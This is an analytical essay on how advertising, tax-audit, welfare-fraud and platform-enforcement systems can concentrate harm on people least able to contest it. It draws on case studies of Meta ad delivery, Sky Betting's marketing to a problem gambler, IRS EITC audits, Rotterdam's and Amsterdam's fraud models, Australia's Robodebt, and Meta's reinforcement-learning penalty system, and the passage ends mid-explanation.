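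The researchers bought ads in pairs, one for a for-profit college and one for a public college. They ran both at the same time with the same budget and target audience, so that differences in who was online or what other advertisers were bidding would affect both ads. They drew the audience from voter records that list race. Meta tells advertisers the location of the people who see an ad but not their race, so the researchers took Black voters from some areas and white voters from others, and used location to infer race.

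The skew is the share of Black people among those who saw the for-profit ad, minus the same share for the public college's ad. If Meta's system delivered the two ads alike, the difference would be close to zero. Instead, Black users made up a larger share of the for-profit ads' audience. This happened with neutral images, and the skew was stronger with more realistic images of the kind that colleges use. A statistically significant skew can still be small. With 10,000 viewers per ad and an audience that is half Black, a gap of 1.4 percentage points would be significant at the usual 5% level.

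The advertiser's settings were identical within each pair, so Meta's delivery system must have produced the difference. This is much cleaner evidence about selection than anything in the scam case. But the audit only measures who sees an ad, not who enrolls, who takes on debt they can't repay, or who was less able to recognize a bad offer. Race is also a poor proxy for low resistance. The system may have learned that Black users are more likely to respond to ads for for-profit colleges because those colleges have recruited in Black communities for decades. It would then be continuing a pattern that human recruiters began, possibly without the advertiser asking for it.

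Earlier audits had found similar skews in job and housing ads, and legal action led Meta to change how it delivers those ads and ads for credit. Imana and colleagues found that Meta had not included education ads in these changes. The platform could evidently reduce a skew when it had to, but fixing some categories of ads did not automatically fix a similar one.

### A problem gambler and his bookmaker

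A British court case shows in more detail how a company's marketing models treated one vulnerable person. The claimant, whom the courts call RTM, describes himself as a recovering gambling addict. He sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming over marketing he received between 2017 and early 2019. The Guardian's *UK betting giants under fire for ads targeting at-risk gamblers* (2025) reports that he lost £46,000 and received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018.

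The company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Its marketing staff used them to group customers and to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. One model estimated how likely a person who bet on sports before matches was to start betting during them as well, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*. The staff then tracked how customers responded to each campaign. The trial judge called this "something of a continuous feedback loop", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court: Sky Betting 'parasitic' in targeting problem gambler*.

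The models labeled RTM a "high-value" customer, and when he stopped using the site, the company was keen to win him back. Bailiwick Express' *Alderney linked company used parasitic practices to exploit problem gambler* reports, citing the judgment, that the company selected him for 114 email campaigns in August 2018 alone. By his account, he was gambling everything he had at the time, re-depositing his winnings immediately and borrowing to continue.

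The company had a separate system for cutting off marketing to customers at high risk of harm, but it never flagged him. Its financial thresholds were so high that he could not have reached them even by betting all the money he could get. The company's witnesses accepted that some of the customers most attractive to its marketing team might also be those most at risk. A model that predicts spending would rate a person who bets heavily and responds to nearly every offer as valuable, and addiction can cause both behaviours.

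This fits the mechanism well, though it is one man's history with no comparison group. The models would probably have sent the same offers to a wealthy customer without an addiction who bet the same amounts at the same hours and clicked on the same emails, so comparing the two men would show no targeting effect. But addiction produced much of RTM's behavior, so matching on behavior would hide the addiction's effect on the offers he received. A better comparison would follow people with and without a gambling problem from the day they opened their accounts.

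Staff also designed the campaigns, chose what the models should predict and set the safety system's thresholds. They could have done all this without planning to exploit addicts. When the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reprimanded Sky Betting in 2024 over a later misuse of advertising cookies, it found no evidence that the company had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers.

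#### What the courts decided about consent

The High Court ruled for RTM in January 2025, holding that he had not given sufficient consent to the cookies, profiling and marketing. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie notice, and in April 2018 he had scrolled through new terms and ticked the boxes at the end. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), the judge considered what he had understood, how freely he had chosen, and the company's proof of his consent. She found that he had clicked without thinking so he could get on with gambling, and that his addiction had impaired his freedom to choose. She called the case finely balanced and limited her decision to his circumstances.

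The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026 on all five of the company's grounds. According to the court's official summary, *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the customer did something to signify agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to show what was in the customer's mind, and the customer's individual vulnerability is irrelevant to the test.

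In The National Archives' *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor*, Lord Justice Warby argued that under the first judge's approach no company could ever be sure of complying, because any customer might have an addiction that the company could not know about. Sellers of alcohol would face the same risk, and so might any business whose customer had clicked under pressure from a blackmailer. The company and the Information Commissioner's Office had both suggested a middle course, in which consent would be doubtful if the company knew or should have known about the addiction. The court rejected that too, partly because it would mean investigating two states of mind instead of one.

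The appeal also corrected the High Court's finding that Sky Betting used cookies to personalize its emails to RTM. According to the company's evidence, it built customer profiles mainly from betting transactions and used cookies for ads on other websites, which RTM had not complained about. The most revealing information about him was therefore his gambling, which the company had to record to take his bets.

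The Court of Appeal sent the case back to the High Court, where RTM can still argue that his data was processed unfairly. Warby suggested that it might be unfair for a company to process someone's data if it knew, or should have known, that a condition had compromised their ability to choose. Sky Betting's lawyer had also conceded that a gambling firm with grounds to know that a customer was a problem gambler could not rely on its "legitimate interests", an alternative to consent in data protection law, to justify marketing to him. Both points depend on what a company has grounds to know, and Sky Betting's safety system had never flagged RTM.

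The UK Supreme Court's *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026) recorded in September 2026 that RTM had permission to appeal on part of his case. The listed issues include whether consent is purely objective. If it is, a company can meet the consent rules with a clear form and keep using models that misclassify compulsion as enthusiasm, unless the duty of fairness or a separate ban on exploiting vulnerability prevents it.

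## Tax audits of low-income claimants in the United States

People who ignore a tax audit risk losing money. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses software to choose many of the people it audits, and it can hold a refund until the taxpayer proves that it is due. Although the IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else for tax year 2014. Much of that gap comes from audits of people who claim one tax credit for low-paid workers.

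### The credit, the letter and the database

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) adds to the income of people with low or moderate earnings. It is refundable, so if the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. About 31 million households receive it, at a cost of $64 billion a year. In 2014 the maximum credit was $496 for workers without children and $6,143 for those with three or more.

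A lot depends on who may claim a child, and the rules are complicated. The child must be related to the claimant in one of several listed ways, live with the claimant for more than half the year, and usually be under 19. A man who helps support his unmarried partner's child cannot claim that child, even if they all live together.

The IRS conducted 94% of its 2014 audits of EITC claimants by mail. It asks for proof and generally disallows the claim if no reply arrives by the deadline. In about two-thirds of these audits it had not yet paid the refund, so a claimant who didn't reply typically lost the credit. Some people never get the letter because they have moved, and others can't understand it or lack the bank records to answer it. These claimants have little ability to contest the decision, even if their claim was correct.

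About three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014 came from a program called the Dependent Database, which selects returns without human review. According to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the program checks each return against a set of rules and two outside databases, one of child support and custody orders and one linking children to their birth parents. It flags returns that conflict with these records. Until 2024, a second model scored the flagged returns by how likely an audit was to change them, based on past audits. The IRS selected returns from the highest score down until it had filled its quota.

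A return that triggered all the same warning rules as another, plus a few more, could still get a lower risk score. Some of the program's risk scores differed by sex and had not changed since 2001.

### Measuring a racial gap without data on race

Elzayn and colleagues had data on 148 million returns but no record of race, so they used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. The method starts with the share of Black people in the population and adjusts it for each clue, assuming that the clues are independent among people of the same race. Suppose that 12% of taxpayers are Black, and that a person's first name is twice as common among Black taxpayers as among others, their surname three times as common and their neighborhood four times as common. The odds of 12 to 88 are then multiplied by 24 (2 × 3 × 4), which gives a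 probability of about 77%.

The researchers used these probabilities in two ways:

- They counted a person with a 77% probability as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. This gave audit rates of 1.24% and 0.43%, a ratio of 2.9. The method understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability, those who are actually Black face more audits.
- They fitted a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises, and compared its values at 0 and 1. This gave a ratio of 4.7. The method overstates the gap if, among people of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability face more audits.

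Elzayn and colleagues checked both conditions using voter records from North Carolina, which list race, and found that both held. The true ratio should therefore lie between the two estimates. They got similar results for several other years between 2010 and 2018.

In the researchers' main breakdown, only about a fifth of the racial gap in audit rates arises because Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. Between 70% and 73% arises because the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants, though other reasonable ways of dividing up the gap put this share anywhere from 32% to 83%. The difference was especially large among unmarried men claiming dependents, where the audit rate was more than four percentage points higher for Black men than for other men.

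### Underpaid tax or overclaimed credits?

Black claimants faced more audits than non-Black claimants who had underpaid by similar amounts, so differences in underpayment do not fully explain the gap in audit rates. To make this comparison, the researchers used nearly 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 for which the IRS had picked returns at random and checked them almost line by line.

The researchers then simulated four rules for choosing whom to audit. Under each rule, they selected 1.45% of the EITC claimants from the random audits, roughly the real audit rate. Two of the rules used the true results of the audits, which no agency could know in advance. The other two used predictions from a model with largely the same information that the IRS has.

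| How the rule ranks EITC claimants | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| By all underpaid tax, true amount | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| By all underpaid tax, predicted amount | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| By overclaimed credits, true amount | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| By overclaimed credits, predicted amount | 2.84% | 1.09% |

Auditing the returns with the most underpaid tax of any kind would reverse the racial gap in audit rates. The largest underpayments come from people who report so little of their business income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Looking only for overclaimed credits produces a gap close to the real one. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children whom the claimant was not entitled to claim. By the researchers' lower estimate of the racial difference, 26.6% of Black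 claimants' returns had such an error, compared with 16.3% of other claimants' returns. Differences in marriage rates probably contribute, because claimants can generally count a stepchild but not an unmarried partner's child.

This is strong evidence that the main explanation is a human choice of target. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who claim credits they don't qualify for, and Congress does not require the IRS to put those errors ahead of other unpaid tax. The high audit rate for EITC claimants dates to a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration and House Republicans preserved the credit's funding in return for tougher enforcement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the IRS keeps its exact selection rules secret and the researchers had to approximate them.

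The choice of target explains only part of the racial gap in audit rates. A perfect search for overclaimed credits would leave a gap of about 1.1 percentage points, but the real gap was almost 2. Prediction errors may account for some of the rest. The father's identity was missing from the birth records of 53.6% of children on Black claimants' returns and 36.9% of those on other claimants' returns, which makes it harder for the IRS to confirm that a Black father's claim is valid. When the researchers removed six inputs that were unevenly distributed by race from a simulated model, it found about as much overclaiming with a much smaller gap. This looks more like neglect than exploitation, since the errors did little to help the model find overclaiming.

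### Ranking by chance, dollars or cost

An agency also has to decide how to rank the errors it is looking for. Suppose it can audit only one of these two people:

| | Worker claiming a credit | Business owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 90% | 40% |
| Size of the error, if there is one | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected amount found | $900 | $8,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $25 | $1,000 |
| Expected amount found per dollar spent | $36 | $8 |

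The agency audits the worker if it ranks people by the chance of any error, but the business owner if it ranks them by the dollars it expects to find. Ranking by dollars found per dollar spent on the audit puts the worker first again.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared two ways of ranking taxpayers for audit, using data from the IRS's random audits of people at all income levels. They simulated auditing 0.644% of taxpayers, the average rate at the time. A model that ranked people by the chance of an error was right 96.5% of the time but found about $3 billion, and it selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes. A model of the same type that ranked people by expected dollars found about $10 billion and focused on high earners, though 23% of its audits turned up nothing substantial. Errors on lower incomes may be easier to predict,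 so an agency that wants to be right as often as possible will tend to audit people with lower incomes.

That result concerns income and doesn't explain the racial gap among EITC claimants. Elzayn and colleagues compared the two rankings and found that ranking by probability widened the racial gap when the target was all underpaid tax but narrowed it when the target was overclaimed credits.

Cost is closer to the mechanism behind exploitation. When Black and colleagues gave their simulated agency a fixed budget of $125 million and had it seek the best return on each dollar, it audited low-income people almost exclusively. Audits of the top tenth of earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. Low-income audits are cheap partly because the IRS conducts them by mail and treats a failure to reply as an admission, so uncontested cases take little staff time. Black and colleagues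 cite a study of EITC mail audits in which up to 75% ended in a finding against the claimant because the claimant did not reply, the mail was undeliverable or the reply was insufficient.

An agency that ranks people by return on cost can therefore drift toward those least able to resist, even if it never measures resistance. Elzayn and colleagues raise a similar concern, that accounting for cost could steer the IRS away from the people who would fight an audit hardest. The simulated pattern resembles the IRS's actual audits in 2014, but that doesn't show that the agency's software made this calculation. Much of the difference in cost also came from the IRS's choice to audit low earners by mail.

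Low-income audits also look less attractive on other measures. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people with below-median incomes. These figures cover whole income groups, while the simulation picked out the most profitable individual returns, so the two results need not conflict. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) finds that face-to-face audits generally make people more compliant in later years, while mail audits sometimes make them less so.

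Changing the target of EITC audits to all underpaid tax would require more money per audit. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that the change would raise the total cost of EITC audits almost tenfold if their number stayed the same, but that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

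### When silence counts as success

The IRS judges its audits of credit claims largely by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the return unchanged. A low rate is supposed to mean the agency is leaving honest taxpayers alone. But GAO found that the IRS recorded a change when a claimant didn't reply to an audit before the refund went out, or replied without enough proof. Between fiscal years 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits that the Dependent Database had selected closed because the claimant didn't reply.

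These outcomes are uncontested, like the default judgments that courts enter against people who don't answer a debt lawsuit. They are a danger because the IRS used past results to plan its next audits. In a hypothetical example, 20% of claims are wrong in each of two groups. In group A, 50% of people don't reply to an audit, and in group B, 10% don't. The example assumes that people with correct claims are as likely not to reply as people with wrong ones.

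| Per 100 audits | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No reply, recorded as a success | 50 | 10 |
| Reply, and the audit finds an error | 10 | 18 |
| Recorded successes | 60 | 28 |
| Claims that were actually wrong | 20 | 20 |

In group A, 40 of the 60 recorded successes are cases where someone lost a credit they were entitled to, compared with 8 of 28 in group B.

Suppose the agency splits its audits equally in the first year, then divides them each year in proportion to the previous year's recorded successes. Group A's share rises from 50% to 68% in the second year, 82% in the third and 91% in the fourth. More data doesn't correct the mistake, because new audits in group A still have a recorded success rate of 60%. An agency that audited the highest-scoring group first would move all its audits to group A at once.

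GAO warned that the IRS could be selecting the kind of returns for which taxpayers don't reply to an audit, instead of those with confirmed errors, but did not measure how often this happened. IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply, so the records may plausibly add to the racial gap. But the officials also estimated that the records overstate errors to a similar degree for Black taxpayers and others. If so, the records would add less to the gap. The officials said past research had not suggested that many people who don't reply qualify for the credit, though they accepted that some probably do.

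#### What random audits can correct

An agency that audits only the returns it already suspects can't discover whether other groups make just as many errors. Random audits fix this by giving every return a known chance of selection, whatever its score, so the agency can estimate how common each kind of error is across the population. The IRS did about 13,500 to 15,500 random audits a year between 2010 and 2014, and both teams of researchers used them to compare ordinary audits with a more reliable measure of who underpays.

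Random selection does not correct for people who don't reply. If the agency picked people at random from groups A and B, mailed them the same letters and still counted a failure to reply as an error, it would again record error rates of 60% and 28%. To avoid this, it would also have to track down people who didn't reply and help them respond, or at least record their cases as unresolved. Even careful random audits miss some errors, particularly tax evasion by people with very high incomes, so they probably understate how much tax this group evades.

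### The case for auditing claimants

The IRS has reasons to check these credits closely. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* reports that the share of EITC money paid out improperly rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, puts the 2025 rate for refundable tax credits overall at 26.5%, or about $28.1 billion. Many of these payments result from honest confusion about the rules, but the government still loses the money. EITC audits are also quick, averaging about five hours by the Bipartisan Policy Center's figures, so the IRS can check many more claims than if each needed a specialist.

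High error rates justify some audits of claimants, but they don't explain why Black claimants faced more audits than others who had underpaid by similar amounts. Low cost is a weaker argument for the audits if they are cheap partly because eligible people fail to reply.

The IRS can also point out that it generally audits higher-income taxpayers at higher rates, as GAO found for 2010 to 2019. Black and colleagues found that after 2010, people in the second to fourth tenths of the income scale (about $6,700 to $26,000) were audited more than those in any higher tenth. Both findings can be true because the top tenth began at about $127,000, so it included many people who earned far less than the millionaires whom the IRS audited most. Even for people earning $1 million to $5 million, the audit rate fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016, as budget cuts reduced the number of examiners who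 could handle complicated returns.

For tax year 2021, the IRS audited 6.6% of people with incomes of $10 million or more and 0.9% of those with incomes of $1 million to $5 million, according to its *Compliance presence*. Tax Policy Center's *Who Gets Audited By The IRS?* reports that rates for most types of tax return were between 0.1% and 0.4%.

### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023 the IRS promised to focus more on wealthy people and large businesses and to add safeguards for EITC claimants. It also told GAO that it planned fewer mail audits focused on certain credits, including the EITC, and was working to add missing parents to the birth records.

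The IRS replaced its scoring model in 2024. In a pilot, the new model chose largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. The IRS also measured the revenue from the audits. But many of the audits still ended because the taxpayer didn't reply or provided too little proof, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from uncontested cases. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate with and without such cases, review its selection programs for bias and test the reliability of the outside databases. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations.

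Staff cuts have since made it harder to shift toward more complicated audits. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, cites a review by the Treasury's tax watchdog showing that the IRS had 17,517 employees in its audit and collection divisions by January 2026, fewer than at the end of fiscal 2023. The division for small businesses and self-employed people stopped opening new audits from March 2025 until the end of that fiscal year. A search for all underpaid tax would mostly find unreported business income, so the pause probably moved the agency further from that goal. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that audits collected $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025.

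In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still focused overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle earners were the least likely to be audited. Elzayn and colleagues' estimates of the racial gap in audit rates stop at tax year 2018, so they can't show whether the new scoring model has narrowed it.

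## Fraud scoring in welfare and on online platforms

Welfare agencies and online platforms also decide whom to suspect, and they rely on machine learning to very different degrees. Rotterdam trained a model on past fraud investigations, and Amsterdam trained a similar one and tried to remove its bias. Meta uses reinforcement learning to decide how to handle suspicious accounts. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula, so it can show whether the people least able to resist are harmed most even when a system doesn't learn.

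### Rotterdam's risk scores

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to benefit cuts or large repayment demands.

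In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model in detail. The city gave them the model and its code, and accidentally sent them the training data. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each of which applies up to nine tests to a person's data and corrects the errors of the trees before it. It uses 315 inputs, including age, neighborhood, length of relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance.

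Braun and colleagues tested the inputs in two ways. They compared groups as they appeared in the data, and they also changed one trait for everyone in copies of the data and scored the copies again. Parents landed in the riskiest tenth about 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would predict. When the researchers set everyone's number of children to one and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the parents' extra risk came from their other traits.

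| Comparison | How much more likely the first group was to be in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| Women and men, other traits equal | 1.25 times |
| People with and without money trouble, as they appeared in the data | More than 2 times |
| Poor and good Dutch, other traits equal | 2.2 times |
| Mothers with money trouble and men with the opposite traits | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

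People with poor Dutch or money trouble probably find it harder to contest an accusation, so the table fits the claim that outcome-optimizing systems drift toward such people. It also fits other explanations. For example, welfare recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and those with children, roommates or unstable incomes have more changes to report and so more chances to make a mistake.

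The training data was also skewed. It came from people the city had already investigated, some at random and others because of anonymous tips, the model's own scores or campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighborhood. About half of these people had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. If tips uncover more violations than campaigns do, and tips more often concern women, the model will rate women as riskier. Results from investigations prompted by the model's scores also fed back into its training, as in the tax audits.

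Age, the model's most important input, looks like a case of neglect. The model gave younger people higher scores, but its training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

The model wasn't very good at finding violations. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks find a violation 21% of the time, checks chosen by the model would find one about 32% of the time. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's accuracy data, called the model "essentially random guessing".

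Braun and colleagues could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often, because Rotterdam withheld the outcomes on privacy grounds. They also have no figures on appeals. The scores would have been hard to contest anyway. The city paused the model in 2021 after outside auditors found that residents could not tell whether it had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center, a journalism nonprofit.

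Rotterdam says it wanted to catch unreported changes early, before people built up large debts to the city. It accepted the finding of bias, said its own tests had reached similar conclusions, and pointed out that it had changed the inputs four times before pausing the model. But its code included a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

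### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about such failures when it began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

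Amsterdam's Smart Check scored new welfare applications on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing.

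The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with non-Western nationalities were almost twice as likely as those with Western ones to be flagged by mistake. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

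| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged by mistake | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were mistakes | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Chance of a flag for an application that needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be right than those on Dutch applicants, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were also far more likely to be flagged. Both can be true because investigators judged about 60% of non-Dutch applications in this data worth investigating, compared with 47% of Dutch ones. When those rates differ, no ordinary model can make every measure equal for both groups. The rates may reflect real errors in the applications or investigators' prejudice, since the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation.

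Amsterdam wanted each group to bear the same burden of mistaken investigations, so it reweighted the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less. Among those that didn't, it did the reverse. The gap between the two groups nearly vanished, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew.

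#### The live pilot

The city ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. It flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than non-Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so a score that was ordinary in the training data should have been unusually high among real applicants. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. If half of the 1,600 applications came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants,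 a 22% gap between the sexes would not be statistically significant.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city had a reasonable case for trying the model. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, the city argued before the pilot that the model treated groups more equally than staff did and was better at picking out applications to investigate. When the city measured its caseworkers' mistakes, it found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, and one of its data scientists objected that stopping meant going back to a process that was also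 biased. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

Smart Check is poor evidence that systems that learn from outcomes drift toward people who can't fight back. Its final model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than recent migrants, even though Dutch citizens would presumably find it easier to deal with a Dutch welfare office. The reversal suggests that which groups were wrongly flagged depended on how the city weighted its data and which applications came in.

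### Robodebt's fixed formula

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and needed no trained model. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) explains how it worked. The government took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the two didn't match, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

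Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for half the year without claiming a benefit, then stops working and claims A$500 a fortnight. She reports everything correctly. Averaging spreads her earnings across the whole year, at A$650 a fortnight. If income at that level would have cut her benefit to A$250, the calculation shows an overpayment of A$250 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, and she appears to owe A$3,250.

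Such cases were common. Professor Whiteford, who analyzed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme, found that almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many also received benefits for only part of the year. He points out in Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unsuitable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

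People therefore got letters because their pay was irregular, whether or not they had misreported anything. Those who couldn't answer were more likely to end up with a false debt, because the government treated the average as proof unless people supplied income details it could use instead. Failing to reply also counted against people in the tax audits, but here officials wrote that into the rules, so no model had to learn that it was profitable.

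By the court's figures, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money, and the settlement has a category for those whose correctly recalculated debt was at least as large as the amount the government had collected from them. The figures don't separate people who found it hard to reply from people who found it easy, so the share of the money that came from each group can't be calculated from them.

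#### What happened when people appealed

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won. The minister Bill Shorten cited the inquiry's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal found that the use of averaging was wrong. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114, but the inquiry found that those decisions had not considered the relevant law, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The tribunal rejected averaging in nearly four-fifths of the 538 cases.

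People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, so this share can't be applied to every debt. But many of these rulings rejected the method itself, which the government was using on hundreds of thousands of people. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why it was unlawful. The government neither appealed these decisions nor stopped averaging. A 2021 court judgment, quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, concluded that doing either could have spared people the hardship that followed.

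There were 424 rulings against averaging and 433,000 people with debts, or about one ruling per thousand people. One person could win an appeal while everyone else's debt stayed the same. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the manager of the government's appeals branch told the inquiry that the branch's 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That explains how an office could miss one ruling, but government lawyers had already warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful.

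#### The Royal Commission and the settlements

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The court quotes the commission's findings at length. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, wanted budget savings and had presented himself as a "welfare cop". The package that contained Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. Morrison had seen the earlier warning that the plan needed new legislation, and the commission found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning had disappeared. He said his approach was to set the direction and expect public servants to deliver it.

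The commission found that it was apparent by the beginning of 2017 that the scheme was unfair, cruel and probably illegal, but it ran for almost three more years. Alan Tudge, the minister then running it, used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism. The court notes many documented deaths connected to the debts, and the latest settlement lets people close to some of those who died claim compensation.

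In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. A settlement the next year added about A$112 million. In June 2026 the court approved another settlement of up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. It followed a new claim, supported by documents from the inquiry, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. In September, AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* put the number of people due compensation at about 125,000.

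Several of the commission's 57 recommendations concern people's ability to resist. The commission told the benefits agency to record anything that might keep a person from responding to a compliance check, and not to let that record expire automatically. It also recommended that the agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows collection, and that it alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions.

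### Newer disputes in Australia and France

Australia has another automated system for penalizing welfare recipients, the targeted compliance framework. More than two years ago, the government began suspending some of the framework's most severe penalties because of an error-ridden IT system and failures to follow social security policy. *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the suspended penalties were due to resume in late October 2026. The employment department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving guidance and training. Advocates reply that the government has not shown how it fixed the unfair and unlawful decisions. The errors alone don't show that the penalties fall hardest on people who can't contest them. Showing that would require comparing who got penalties with who succeeded in overturning them.

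As of June 2025, campaigners were taking France's national welfare authority, CNAF, to court over an algorithm that they say discriminates against disabled people and those with low incomes, the Pulitzer Center reports. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias. Even if the campaigners are right about who gets flagged, the court would need the results of investigations and appeals to tell whether the model finds errors or just easy cases.

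### How Meta's system chooses penalties

Online platforms can learn from the effects of their penalties much faster than a welfare office can. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a reinforcement learning (RL) system that Meta used on Facebook and Instagram against scraping, the automated collection of users' data. Separate classifiers first flag suspicious accounts, and the RL system then selects a response to each one. For example, it can temporarily disable the account, make the user log in again or do nothing. On Instagram, it can also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for bots.

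The system predicts how each action would affect abuse and the costs of enforcement, then adds them up:

score = change in abuse + w × cost

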